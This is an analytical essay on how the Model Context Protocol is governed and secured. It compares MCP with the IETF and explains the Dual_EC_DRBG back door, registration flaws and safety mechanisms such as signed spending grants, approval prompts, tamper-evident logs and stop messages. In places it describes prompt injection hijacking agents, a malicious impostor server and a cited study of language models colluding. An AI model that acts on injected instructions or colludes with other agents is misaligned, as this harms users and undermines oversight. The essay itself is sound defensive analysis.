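The AAIF's board handles money, recruitment and new projects, while each project makes its own technical decisions, so a board seat doesn't give a member control of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When Anthropic donated MCP, the project told developers that "little changes" and that the same maintainers would stay in charge.

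The project's governance rules let the two lead maintainers veto any decision and appoint and remove the core maintainers. The lead maintainers hold their role for life, and the contributor rules include no path to it. If one leaves, the other chooses the successor. A general clause allows the project to revoke a role for misconduct or long absence, but it doesn't specify who could use it against a lead maintainer.

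Lead maintainers serve "for life" but can step down, as Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's inventors, has done. Den Delimarsky has joined David Soria Parra in the role, according to an April post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Both work at Anthropic, and Delimarsky used to work at Microsoft.

The project gives roles to individuals and reserves no seats for companies, partly to prevent capture by any one organisation. A maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. But both people with a veto currently work for the company that donated the protocol, and all the core maintainers, including Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI, work for platinum members of the AAIF. The rules include some safeguards against conflicts of interest. For example, maintainers must put the project's interests above any employer's, and a core maintainer who settles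 a dispute within a working group can't share an employer with either side.

People below the lead maintainers can't easily change these arrangements. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, which then needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the legal entity that the Linux Foundation set up for its projects. The core maintainers can therefore block an amendment, but the lead maintainers could replace those who opposed it. Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with Kubernetes, whose active contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

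The bodies also have members in common. A lead maintainer of MCP chairs the AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer co-chairs it, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. Bucknall and colleagues worry that if someone abused these positions, nobody outside a few companies could do much about it, though they don't accuse anyone of doing so.

### The IETF's lottery

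The IETF has no members and takes no formal votes. People in a working group argue until the chair judges that they have reached rough consensus, and they sometimes hum to show how much support an idea has.

A nominating committee fills the main leadership posts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), mostly for two-year terms. Its ten voting members are drawn at random from volunteers, who can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings. The draw uses public random numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check it, and no more than two of the ten can have the same employer. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a second random draw creates a recall committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

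A company can't easily buy influence over a committee whose members nobody knows in advance, but it can pay people to do the technical work, and many companies do. Participants officially speak only for themselves, but an engineer who is paid to work on a standard full-time has far more time to shape it than a volunteer at a charity. A handful of companies employ the people who proposed many of the key protocols.

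Authorship is also concentrated. Bucknall and colleagues cite research in which the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of draft standards documents between 2010 and 2019. That is a large share for an organisation that prides itself on openness, though everyone else still wrote more than half. Another critic describes a confrontational style of argument that puts off non-profit groups. Random selection doesn't help people who felt too unwelcome to attend the three meetings required to qualify.

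### Is a small group better for security?

The project says it keeps MCP's core group small to give the protocol a coherent technical direction while it grows, which is a reasonable defence. OSI showed the danger of trying to satisfy everyone. A small group can also move fast. MCP Apps, the extension for interactive programs, came out less than seven weeks after the AAIF was founded. Nalley, who chairs the AAIF's board and works at Amazon Web Services, credits the foundation's neutral governance for the collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic that produced the extension. But the two companies had published a proposal for it in November 2025, before the foundation existed.

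Concentrated power could be good for security. Many security measures take developers time and mostly benefit other people, so a vote of everyone affected might well reject measures that two lead maintainers could insist on. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't assess whether MCP's leaders have made good decisions. They distinguish between listening to the people affected and making decisions that serve them, and a small group might do the second well even if it does the first badly.

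The response to OX Security shows that those with the power to impose a fix may not use it. The maintainers' employers sell apps and cloud services that depend on MCP being easy to adopt, so they have a reason to avoid changes that break existing servers, but they also have a reason to prevent a scandal. It's hard to predict which reason will matter more in a given case, and outsiders can't overrule the decision.

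Developers who dislike a decision can copy MCP's code and start a rival version. The threat of doing so works well in small projects, but it is weaker here because the companies that would have to support the rival already support MCP through the AAIF. The lead maintainers still can't force others to adopt their decisions. If OpenAI refused to implement a new requirement in ChatGPT, most server developers would probably ignore the requirement too.

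If speed is the reason for central control, that control should loosen as MCP matures. The AAIF's veto expires after three years, but Bucknall and colleagues found no end date for any other part of the arrangements.

### The IETF refuses to design for wiretapping

In 1999, engineers writing protocols for telephone calls over the internet considered whether to build in features for wiretapping. Phone companies in the United States and elsewhere were legally required to let police with proper authorisation listen to calls, and a standard feature would have made it cheaper to comply.

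On an open mailing list and at a meeting in Washington, IETF participants debated whether to consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. The IETF's leaders published the outcome in May 2000 as RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, which said the IETF would not consider them. RFC 2804 took no position on whether wiretapping was right. It argued that laws differ too much between countries for a global standard to satisfy them all, and that any wiretapping feature makes a protocol more complicated and therefore less secure.

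Events in Greece supported the second argument. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception features in Vodafone Greece's equipment to listen to more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Nobody had ordered those wiretaps, but the equipment could carry them out.

The IETF's refusal didn't stop governments from wiretapping internet calls. European telecommunications engineers wrote interception standards elsewhere, and Cisco published a design for its own equipment in 2004. But it did keep interception out of the IETF's core protocols, so a country or company that wanted it had to add and maintain it separately. Even when standards bodies can't prevent a feature, they can often choose whether to make it the default or leave others to add it themselves.

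The way the IETF decided also matters, because anyone could join the argument and participants could have tried to recall the leaders who signed the policy. If a government asked for a way to monitor agents' tool calls through MCP, the public could comment on the proposal, but the same eight people would decide.

### A US standard with a suspected back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. An attacker who can predict the numbers a computer will use to create its keys can read its messages, however strong the encryption is. In 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four approved methods for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted one of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

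The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, called P and Q, which the standard printed in full. The computer also keeps a secret number, s, and repeats these steps:

1. It multiplies Q by s, using a special kind of multiplication for points on a curve, and outputs most of the digits of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s and uses the result as the next secret number.

Working backwards from sQ to s is practically impossible, so the output should look random. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output, this person can find the point sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the few missing digits. Multiplying it by d gives d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, which is the next secret number, so the person can predict everything the generator produces from then on.

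The NSA supplied the points in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, and the standard didn't explain how the agency had picked them. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, showed that there could exist a secret number d, relating the points, that would let anyone who knew it predict the generator's output. They didn't claim that anyone had it. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, and connected this to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published proof that the NSA knew d.

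The generator was slow, and few engineers would have chosen it on its merits. It spread anyway because NIST's approval matters to anyone who sells security products to the US government. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one product, although RSA denied knowingly including a flawed one. An intruder later exploited the same design at Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker. Juniper used the generator with its own value of Q, and in 2012 the intruder secretly replaced that value, which would have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

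ISO's more formal procedures didn't prevent this, and its national delegations approved the same generator in 2005. Publishing the details did let outsiders find the problem, but the generator stayed in the standard for more than six years afterward. Outside reviewers told NIST in 2014 that it could take the NSA's advice but needed enough expertise of its own to be able to reject it.

With MCP, as with Q, a choice made by a few people can reach a great many products. But MCP contains nothing as obscure as Q, and anyone who reads the page can see a weak default about user approval.

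### China, the United States and the ITU

All eight platinum members of the AAIF are American companies. China has been writing its own agent standards, and on 26 June 2026 its market regulator released the country's first national standard for connecting agents, in seven parts. The standard covers how agents identify themselves, find one another, collaborate and call tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*), so it covers the same areas as both MCP and A2A.

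China's standard also goes further than either protocol on identity. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that the aim is a single identity system for all agents, with codes for each one. This could make it much easier to trace an agent that commits fraud, but also easier for the government to monitor or exclude agents it dislikes. Cao calls the standard a guideline, so its effect will depend on whether regulators and large customers insist on it.

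China is promoting agent standards at home and abroad. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, it presented plans to standardise how agents collaborate, according to Chen's *China pushes AI agent interoperability and space computing at WAIC 2026* (2026). In November, a state research academy and 19 other organisations signed a voluntary agreement on agents that includes improving interoperability. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the signatories.

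The companies haven't split into two camps. Huawei signed the Chinese agreement, is a gold member of the AAIF and uses A2A in its phones. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, became a gold member in October. A company that sells in many countries has good reason to support every standard its customers might require, and to keep some influence over each.

The ITU offers governments a place to negotiate, but its work is at a much earlier stage. In July it set up a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. Constantin (2026) explains in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the ITU uses such groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists. This one will work on how to keep agents identifiable, accountable and under human control. An earlier ITU report, *AI Standards for Global Impact*, concluded that protocols like MCP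 and A2A need guidance from institutions and policymakers.

At the ITU's main conference in November, 179 countries agreed on priorities that include AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* points out that the closing announcement left questions open about the ITU's role in governing the internet. Countries that want governments to have more say over the internet have often preferred the ITU to the IETF, where governments have no formal role.

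The United States has tried to lead these bodies as well as compete with them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to use America's position in international standards bodies to counter authoritarian influence, and NIST's initiative on agent standards has a similar aim. The ITU's American head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, whose predecessor was Chinese, won a second four-year term in November with US sponsorship and 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The head of the ITU can influence its priorities and staff, but member countries and companies write the standards. The post therefore gives the United States less control over agents than Anthropic's two lead maintainers have over MCP.

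Rival message formats needn't stop agents from working together, but identity requirements could. If an Irish travel agent wants to book a room through a Chinese hotel's agent, a gateway could translate an A2A message into the Chinese format without much trouble. But if the hotel's agent accepted requests only from agents with a Chinese identity code, whoever issues the codes would decide which foreign agents could do business there.

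## Can security be added after a standard has spread?

The early internet's designers gave security little priority because its users were a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another. In November 1988, Cornell student Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between machines and disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Engineers have been adding protection to the internet's protocols ever since. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agent protocols could fall behind on security in the same way, though they don't claim to have shown that MCP already has.

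### Why a working fix may not spread

Some obstacles are practical. A secure version of a standard may cost money to install, slow a service down or fail to work with products people already have. Companies can keep those products working by running the old version alongside the new one, but attackers can still exploit the old one.

Other obstacles are economic. Suppose 100 companies could each install a fix for €1,000, and each company that installs it gains €20 of protection for every other company that has it. If all 100 install it, each gains 99 × €20 = €1,980, nearly twice what it paid. But the first company to install it pays €1,000 and gains nothing. A company gains more than it pays only when more than 50 others have the fix. As a result, a fix that works can go unused for years.

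Outside help can change this. If free tools cut the cost to €100, a company comes out ahead once more than five others have the fix. If a law requires 51 companies to install it at the original price, the other 49 also come out ahead by installing it.

### What finally spread HTTPS

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, originally sent everything unencrypted, so whoever ran a café's network could read or alter a page on its way to a customer's laptop. In 2000, four years after HTTP/1.0, the IETF published HTTPS, which encrypts the same traffic. Yet in 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all.

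For years, HTTPS was used mainly for payments, because the card industry required it. Other site owners who wanted it had to buy a certificate, a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site. They then had to set the certificate up, which even specialists found difficult. Site owners bore the expense and did the work, but visitors got most of the benefit.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates and automated their setup. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, so sites that didn't switch risked losing visitors. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

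These changes overlapped, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed. The mandate can't have been enough on its own, since it covered only federal sites and half of the popular sites still defaulted to HTTP the following year. Browser warnings had an unusually wide effect because a few companies make the browsers that nearly everyone uses.

HTTPS was also a fairly easy case. A site could adopt it alone and protect its own visitors immediately, without waiting for other sites.

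### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

Three other internet upgrades have had a harder time:

| Upgrade | What it does | Published | Use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses than IPv4, the older version | 1998 | About 50% of users |
| DNSSEC | Lets a computer check that it has the genuine address for a website | 2005 | Under 10% |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses | 2012 | Recently reached 50% coverage |

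An IPv6-only computer can't communicate directly with an IPv4-only one, so early adopters had to keep supporting both. Bucknall and colleagues count IPv6 among the secure protocols, but its main purpose was to deal with a shortage of addresses, so it is better evidence about how hard it is to replace a standard than about security.

DNSSEC most resembles the example of the 100 companies. If a bank signs its address records, the signature protects only customers whose network provider checks it. Providers have little reason to check while so few domains have signatures.

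Bucknall and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate slow adoption, so they can't show how often adoption is slow. ARPANET's switch to TCP/IP was much quicker, because one government department controlled the whole network.

### How MCP clients register

Before an app can send a user to a login service, the service must be able to identify the app. Traditionally, the developer registers the app with the service in advance. That works badly for MCP, because the developer can't know which servers users will want to connect to.

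In March 2025, MCP recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an app register itself when it first connects. The engineer Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025), said that practically nobody had implemented this before MCP. Server developers therefore had to implement an unfamiliar security feature correctly, often without the necessary expertise.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers and found flaws in how 115 of them (96.6%) handled registration. Some of the flaws it found could let an attacker take over a user's account.

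That percentage applies to a narrow group. The researchers found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. They drew all 119 from those 1,118, after leaving out 316 servers that were behind strict company access controls and probably better protected. Flaws like these are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth login providers failed to address at least one known threat.

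Another 40.55% of the live servers required no login. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed over 5,000 customer records.

MCP's maintainers had changed their preferred method for identifying apps in the November 2025 version, before the study came out in May 2026. Under the new method, an app identifies itself with a web address that its developer controls. The login service reads the app's details from that address, so it no longer has to accept whatever a stranger submits. The maintainers kept the old method as a fallback because some login services don't support the new one, according to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026).

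In July 2026, the maintainers marked the old method for removal. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows them to remove it in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027, which on the current schedule means September 2027. That would be 22 months after they first preferred the replacement. This is quick compared with HTTPS, but MCP is only two years old. Removing the method from the specification also won't switch it off on servers that already use it.

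One popular app can delay the change for many servers. In *MCP OAuth*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users began asking for the new method in January 2026, and the company replied more than once that it had no date yet. One server operator called Cursor "one of the biggest holdouts" keeping them from disabling the old method. The delay hurt Cursor too, as another user reported switching to Visual Studio Code whenever they needed a server that used the new method.

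In the July version, the maintainers removed sessions outright but kept the old registration method for at least another year. Official toolkits can support both old and new connections, which made the loss of sessions less disruptive. But the maintainers can't update login services that other companies run.

### Who should protect the settings?

The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic, described earlier, was about how an app uses a command from its settings to launch a local server. OX called this an architectural flaw in MCP. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, OX complained that the toolkits neither check the command nor warn developers about the danger. OX reported the problem to many MCP providers, and most of those that replied suggested the behaviour was by design.

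Anthropic replied that MCP relies on settings being trustworthy and that protecting them is up to the host's developer. That is reasonable for an app on one person's computer. The feature exists to start programs the user has chosen, and an attacker who can change files on that computer can often do harm in other ways. The argument is weaker for a product that accepts settings from other people. OX's strongest point is that a single check in the toolkits could protect users of every app built on them, including apps whose developers never considered the problem.

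The proposed fix would have taken a lot of work, though, because the developer of every local server would have had to publish a manifest, a file describing the server in a form that clients can verify. The number of local servers was also growing quickly. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 9,192 servers in MCP's official registry offered local installation on 14 July and 11,754 did on 22 August. A delay of less than six weeks would therefore have added about 2,600 manifests.

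Many of those servers may not work, so blocking them would not affect users. Afsar tried to start a random sample of 400 local servers, and 37.5% failed to start or complete a connection, not counting those that needed credentials. The registry leaves out servers that companies keep private, so nobody knows the full effect of blocking.

Clients could also introduce the rule gradually, as browsers did with HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that official toolkits could warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. Existing servers would keep working, but their developers would have a reason to publish a manifest before clients started blocking servers without one.

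### How quickly did MCP move to its July version?

Large providers moved to the July 2026 version quickly. GitHub (2026) announced support five days before the release, and the four main toolkits were ready on release day. *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes support from Cloudflare, Amazon and others within days, and concludes that the ecosystem adopted the version "almost immediately". But the foundation was promoting its own project, and its examples were companies with engineers ready to do the work.

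Smaller users seem to have been slower to upgrade. *Migrate to the MCP 2026-07-28 Spec* (Tiwari, 2026) reported in late November that many clients still ran toolkits from 2025, including internal tools that nobody had touched and desktop apps whose users never updated them. These clients can't connect to a server that supports only the new version, so Tiwari advises that public servers support both versions. The new TypeScript toolkit supports both by default. Tiwari doesn't estimate how many clients are out of date.

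Afsar's data can't show how many servers supported the July version. Of 195 working servers in the August sample, 192 agreed to use a version from June 2025. But that was apparently the version Afsar's test program requested, and a server that supports several versions will normally accept the one the client requests.

Even the companies that adopted the July version quickly are a poor guide to how fast a security fix would spread, because the new version made their servers cheaper to run whether or not anyone else adopted it. GitHub no longer had to write to a database for each new connection and read from it for each request. Manufact, which hosts thousands of MCP servers, said the new toolkit made its package about 83% smaller and 25% faster.

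The version also included stricter login rules, so clients that upgraded for other reasons had to follow them too. Safetensors had a similar advantage because it was faster as well as safer. MCP's maintainers could spread other protections by releasing them with features developers want.

### Are agent protocols easier to fix?

MCP is growing much faster than the early internet did, which leaves less time to fix flaws while that is still easy. Its official registry grew from 16,548 to 24,135 servers in the 39 days between Afsar's two counts. But its maintainers have reacted faster too. They added OAuth four months after MCP's launch and made a new registration method the preferred one eight months after that.

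A few large clients can also change the incentives for everyone else, as browser makers did. If Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code all stopped using the old registration method, most public servers would soon have to support the new one. This works best for rules that a client can check. A client can easily detect which registration method a server offers, but not whether the company running it stores customer data safely.

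A fix to one of MCP's shared toolkits protects a server only after its operator installs the fix. Automatic updates would deliver fixes faster, but they can deliver attacks too, as the malicious Postmark server did. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with several versions had changed what they advertised to clients, often silently. Silent changes tripled the odds of a serious security finding.

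AI could make the repairs much less work. Most new MCP servers already show signs of AI assistance, and Tiwari describes the code changes for the July version as small. A coding agent could probably update a simple server with little help. But someone still has to ask it to, and many of the servers that failed to start when Afsar tried them probably have nobody maintaining them.

Better models can improve security without any change to the servers. Developers release new models every few months, and a model that is better at resisting malicious instructions makes its users safer with every server they connect. HTTPS could not spread this way, because each site had to install it. However, the web had a complete technical solution by 2000 that only had to be adopted, whereas prompt injection has no reliable solution yet, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge.

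## Which safety functions could an agent protocol carry?

A protocol can carry a safety rule only if one party can send something that another party can check. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to behave well with teaching people to drive, and shared protocols with traffic lights and speed cameras, which still matter when some drivers are bad.

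| Function | What the message would contain | Who would check it | Harm it would reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | A signed ID for the agent and its operator | The service it contacts | Impersonation, and fraud that nobody can trace |
| Proof of delegation | A signed statement of whom the agent acts for | The service | Agents acting for people who never agreed |
| Limited permissions | Allowed actions, a spending limit and an expiry time | The service, on every call | Damage by a mistaken or hijacked agent |
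| Human approval | The exact action and the person's answer | The host or the service | Serious actions that the user didn't want |
| Tamper-evident log | Each action, with a code that reveals later changes | An auditor | Cover-ups and disputes |
| Stop message | The task's ID and proof of the right to end it | Every agent and service working on the task | Harm that continues after someone notices it |
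| Verified registry | A tool's publisher and its approved version | The host, at installation and after updates | Impostor tools and silent changes |
| Incident report | The agent, the tool version and what happened | Whoever runs the reporting system | The same failure happening elsewhere |

Some of these safety functions help even if only one company adopts them. Chan and colleagues point out that a way to step in and correct an agent is useful immediately, whereas an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Approval screens could therefore spread much sooner than a shared identity system.

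### Who is the agent, and whom does it act for?

Many people give an agent their own password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* explains that this removes accountability, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Long-lived access keys have a similar problem, because anyone who copies a key can use it, and people often leave keys in settings files and logs.

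*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate credential for the agent. A service could use it to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, so services wouldn't need an entirely new system.

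Credentials could also prevent honest mistakes. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it everything, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. This works only if the issuer described the agent accurately.

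Most of this work is still in draft. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard ways to represent an agent's identity and the chain of people and agents it acts for. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) recommends giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity.

NIST is still gathering opinions on how to identify and authorize AI agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November, the NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave the project's status as "Soliciting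 Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"; the paper used "AI".) The project will begin with agents inside companies and, for now, leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, which a shop or a bank would most want to check.

### A purchase with a $200 limit

Suppose a user wants a printer and some paper for at most $200 in total. The user's shopping agent asks a second agent to buy the printer, and the second agent pays through a payment tool. The request that reaches the tool might look like this, in an invented format:

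```json
{"grant": "g-71",
 "chain": [
   {"from": "user", "to": "shopping-agent",
    "task": "buy a printer and paper",
    "max_total": 200, "expires": "18:00",
    "signature": "..."},
   {"from": "shopping-agent", "to": "printer-agent",
    "task": "buy a printer",
    "max_total": 180, "expires": "17:00",
    "signature": "..."}],
 "request": {"action": "pay",
   "seller": "Example Office", "amount": 172}}
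```

Each step has its own check:

| Step | Check | What the check would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the shopping agent $200 | The user's app shows the limit and signs only after the user confirms it | A limit the user never saw |
| The shopping agent gives the printer agent $180 | The printer agent compares its limits with the user's | A limit of $250, or one that expires at midnight |
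| The printer agent asks to pay $172 | The payment tool checks both signatures, the limits, the time and the sender's key | A $190 printer |
| The payment tool pays the seller | The tool adds $172 to the total spent under g-71 | A later order for $30 of paper |

The payment tool has to repeat the earlier checks, because a prompt injection could have hijacked either agent. It also has to confirm that the sender holds the printer agent's secret key. Otherwise, anyone who found a copy of this message in a log could spend the money.

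The last check is easy to forget because each order can look fine on its own. If the shopping agent has already spent $172 of its $200 limit, a $30 order for paper is under the limit by itself but brings the total to $202. Delegation makes this worse. If the shopping agent gave three helpers $200 each, no helper's limit would exceed the user's, yet together they could spend $600. The payment tool must therefore keep one running total for the user's original grant. A second payment tool wouldn't have that total, so the grant should also name the one tool that may accept it.

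No widely used standard supports all of this yet. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of agent identity standards, found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace permission back to the original person. NIST mentions a draft called Transaction Tokens, meant to help ensure permissions shrink as agents pass them on. Some payment protocols already carry a signed spending limit, though only for purchases.

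A simple purchase may not need the chain. For flights, South and colleagues suggest that the booking service store the user's card and enforce the limit, so the card number never enters the model's input. A card with a $200 cap would protect the user's budget about as well as the signed grants. Neither would protect the user from a bad choice, since a $172 printer that doesn't work with the user's computer would pass every check.

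### How often do apps ask first?

The grant could also require the user's approval for any payment over $100. The payment tool would send the user the item, seller and price, and pay only after receiving a signed approval. MCP has no standard field for a signed approval, so the approval step depends on the host.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, examined how many hosts ask. They searched GitHub for apps that use MCP servers, left out projects with fewer than 10 stars, and had GPT-5 models classify the code of 1,723 apps. When they checked 30 random apps by hand, 96.5% of the labels were right.

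| Control | Share of apps |
|---|---|
| The app logs at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| The user can switch servers or tools on and off | 77.2% |
| The app waits for approval before running a tool | 37.2% |
| The app has neither switches nor approval | 20.0% |

In nearly two-thirds of the apps, the model's request alone is enough to run any tool that is switched on. NextChat, for example, logs the request and runs it. ChatMCP, by contrast, shows a dialog that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call.

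These figures could overstate or understate how well users are protected. About 31% of the projects are developer tools or infrastructure, where an approval prompt may make little sense. But an app counts as asking for approval even if the user can tell it to always allow a tool. The study also leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT, and it counts projects rather than users, even though a few popular apps with good approval screens could protect more people than hundreds of small projects.

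More prompts could make users less careful, which NIST compares to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one out of habit. The channel for questions can itself be dangerous, because an agent can use it to ask for a password. (MCP warns developers against this.)

NIST mentions one alternative, a "flight plan" that the user approves in advance. A user buying the printer could approve the whole purchase once instead of approving every search and comparison. The agent would ask again only if it needed to do something outside the plan.

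### Keeping records and stopping an agent

If the printer never arrives, the user, the agents' operators and the payment company may disagree about what happened. A log can settle the matter only if nobody has altered it. A hash chain is one way to reveal changes. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone changes $172 to $272 in an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in the next entry.

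The log's owner could still rewrite all the later entries to match. To prevent this, an outsider such as the payment company could keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. But no fingerprint can reveal an action that the software never recorded. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their intent, which is even harder because the reason a model records for an action may be wrong.

A stop message needs to include proof that the sender has the right to end the task, or a rival could cancel other people's orders. It also has to reach every agent working on the task. If the printer agent has hired a third agent, it must pass the message on to that agent. A2A already has a cancelled status for tasks, but a malfunctioning or hijacked agent may carry on working.

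Removing the agent's permissions is more reliable. If the payment tool checks that g-71 is still valid before every payment, the user can revoke the grant and the next payment will fail, whatever the agents do. Short expiry times give similar protection without that check. If a permission lasts five minutes, the agent can spend for at most five more minutes after the user stops renewing it.

Neither method reverses a payment that has gone through. Chan and colleagues list rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as a separate kind of infrastructure. A rollback is easy for a calendar entry but impossible for an email that someone has already read.

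### Verified tools and incident reports

A verified registry could record each tool's publisher and a fingerprint of the approved version. The host would check both before installing the tool and after each update. This could have helped against the Postmark impostor, because its publisher wasn't Postmark and the malicious update would have changed its fingerprint. But harmless updates change fingerprints too, so someone would still have to review each new version. The method also works less well for remote servers, because a host can check their tool descriptions but not the code they run.

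Good management matters as much as the technology. In a response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributes many of the risks less to the format of credentials than to weak management of trust, such as improvised lists of approved servers and poor ways to withdraw approval. A registry that took weeks to remove a malicious tool would give its users false confidence.

Incident reports could speed up the removal of harmful servers. If a user reported that version 1.0.16 of a server was copying emails, the registry could warn everyone who had installed it. Majeed and colleagues point out that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own, although general databases cover some of them, including the Postmark impostor.

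Companies would also need to know which of their apps use the server. This is hard to find out because apps don't store their server lists in a standard place. Among apps that keep the list in a file, only 30.7% use the most common file name, `mcp.json`.

A protocol could standardise the format of incident reports, but people would still have to investigate them. A competitor could file false reports, and genuine ones may contain private data.

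### What five protocols lacked in June 2026

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compares five protocols against six requirements for governing groups of agents. The protocols are MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

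| Requirement | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Structured debate | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Recording minority views | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Escalation to a human | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
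| Tamper-evident audit | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |

These requirements suit agents that make decisions together. Kang and Diponegoro drew them partly from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and from the rules of parliamentary debate. In their example, five agents decide whether a system's design meets compliance rules. They cast votes that stay sealed until all five have voted, and if their average confidence falls below 0.6, the decision goes to a vice-president.

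Such procedures might well matter for groups of agents. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment in which governance mechanisms reduced collusion among language models from 50% to 5.6%. But most current uses, such as buying a printer, don't require a vote, so the lack of voting isn't a safety problem for them. Audit and escalation matter much more, because even a single agent can make a serious mistake.

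Kang and Diponegoro also define escalation strictly. MCP lets a server ask the user a question, but they don't count this as escalation because MCP has no rule for when a decision must go to a person. They don't discuss A2A's pause for authorisation. A looser definition would probably have given both protocols partial credit.

Parts of the analysis are already out of date. It gave MCP partial credit for audit partly because of sessions, which MCP's July 2026 version later removed. IBM had also agreed to merge ACP into A2A almost a year before the analysis.

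Kang and Diponegoro assessed only what the specifications contain, so a low score doesn't show that real apps lack these features. Most of the apps in Majeed and colleagues' study keep logs, for example, though few of those logs are likely to be tamper-evident. A2A's extensions could in theory carry all six functions, but as of June nobody had proposed an extension that did.

### Can services refuse unidentified agents?

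Proof of identity mostly helps people trace harm afterwards, which may deter those with something to lose. It doesn't show good intent, since a criminal can set up a real company, register an agent properly and still commit fraud. An honest person's agent can also pass every identity check after a malicious web page has hijacked it. Spending limits are more useful against hijacking because they cap the damage.

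An agent may also bypass the protocol. If it has a browser, it can log in to a shop as the user and pay with a card saved there, without any grant or payment tool. An agent running under the user's computer account can do much of what the user can. NIST acknowledges that services may have trouble telling such an agent from a person.

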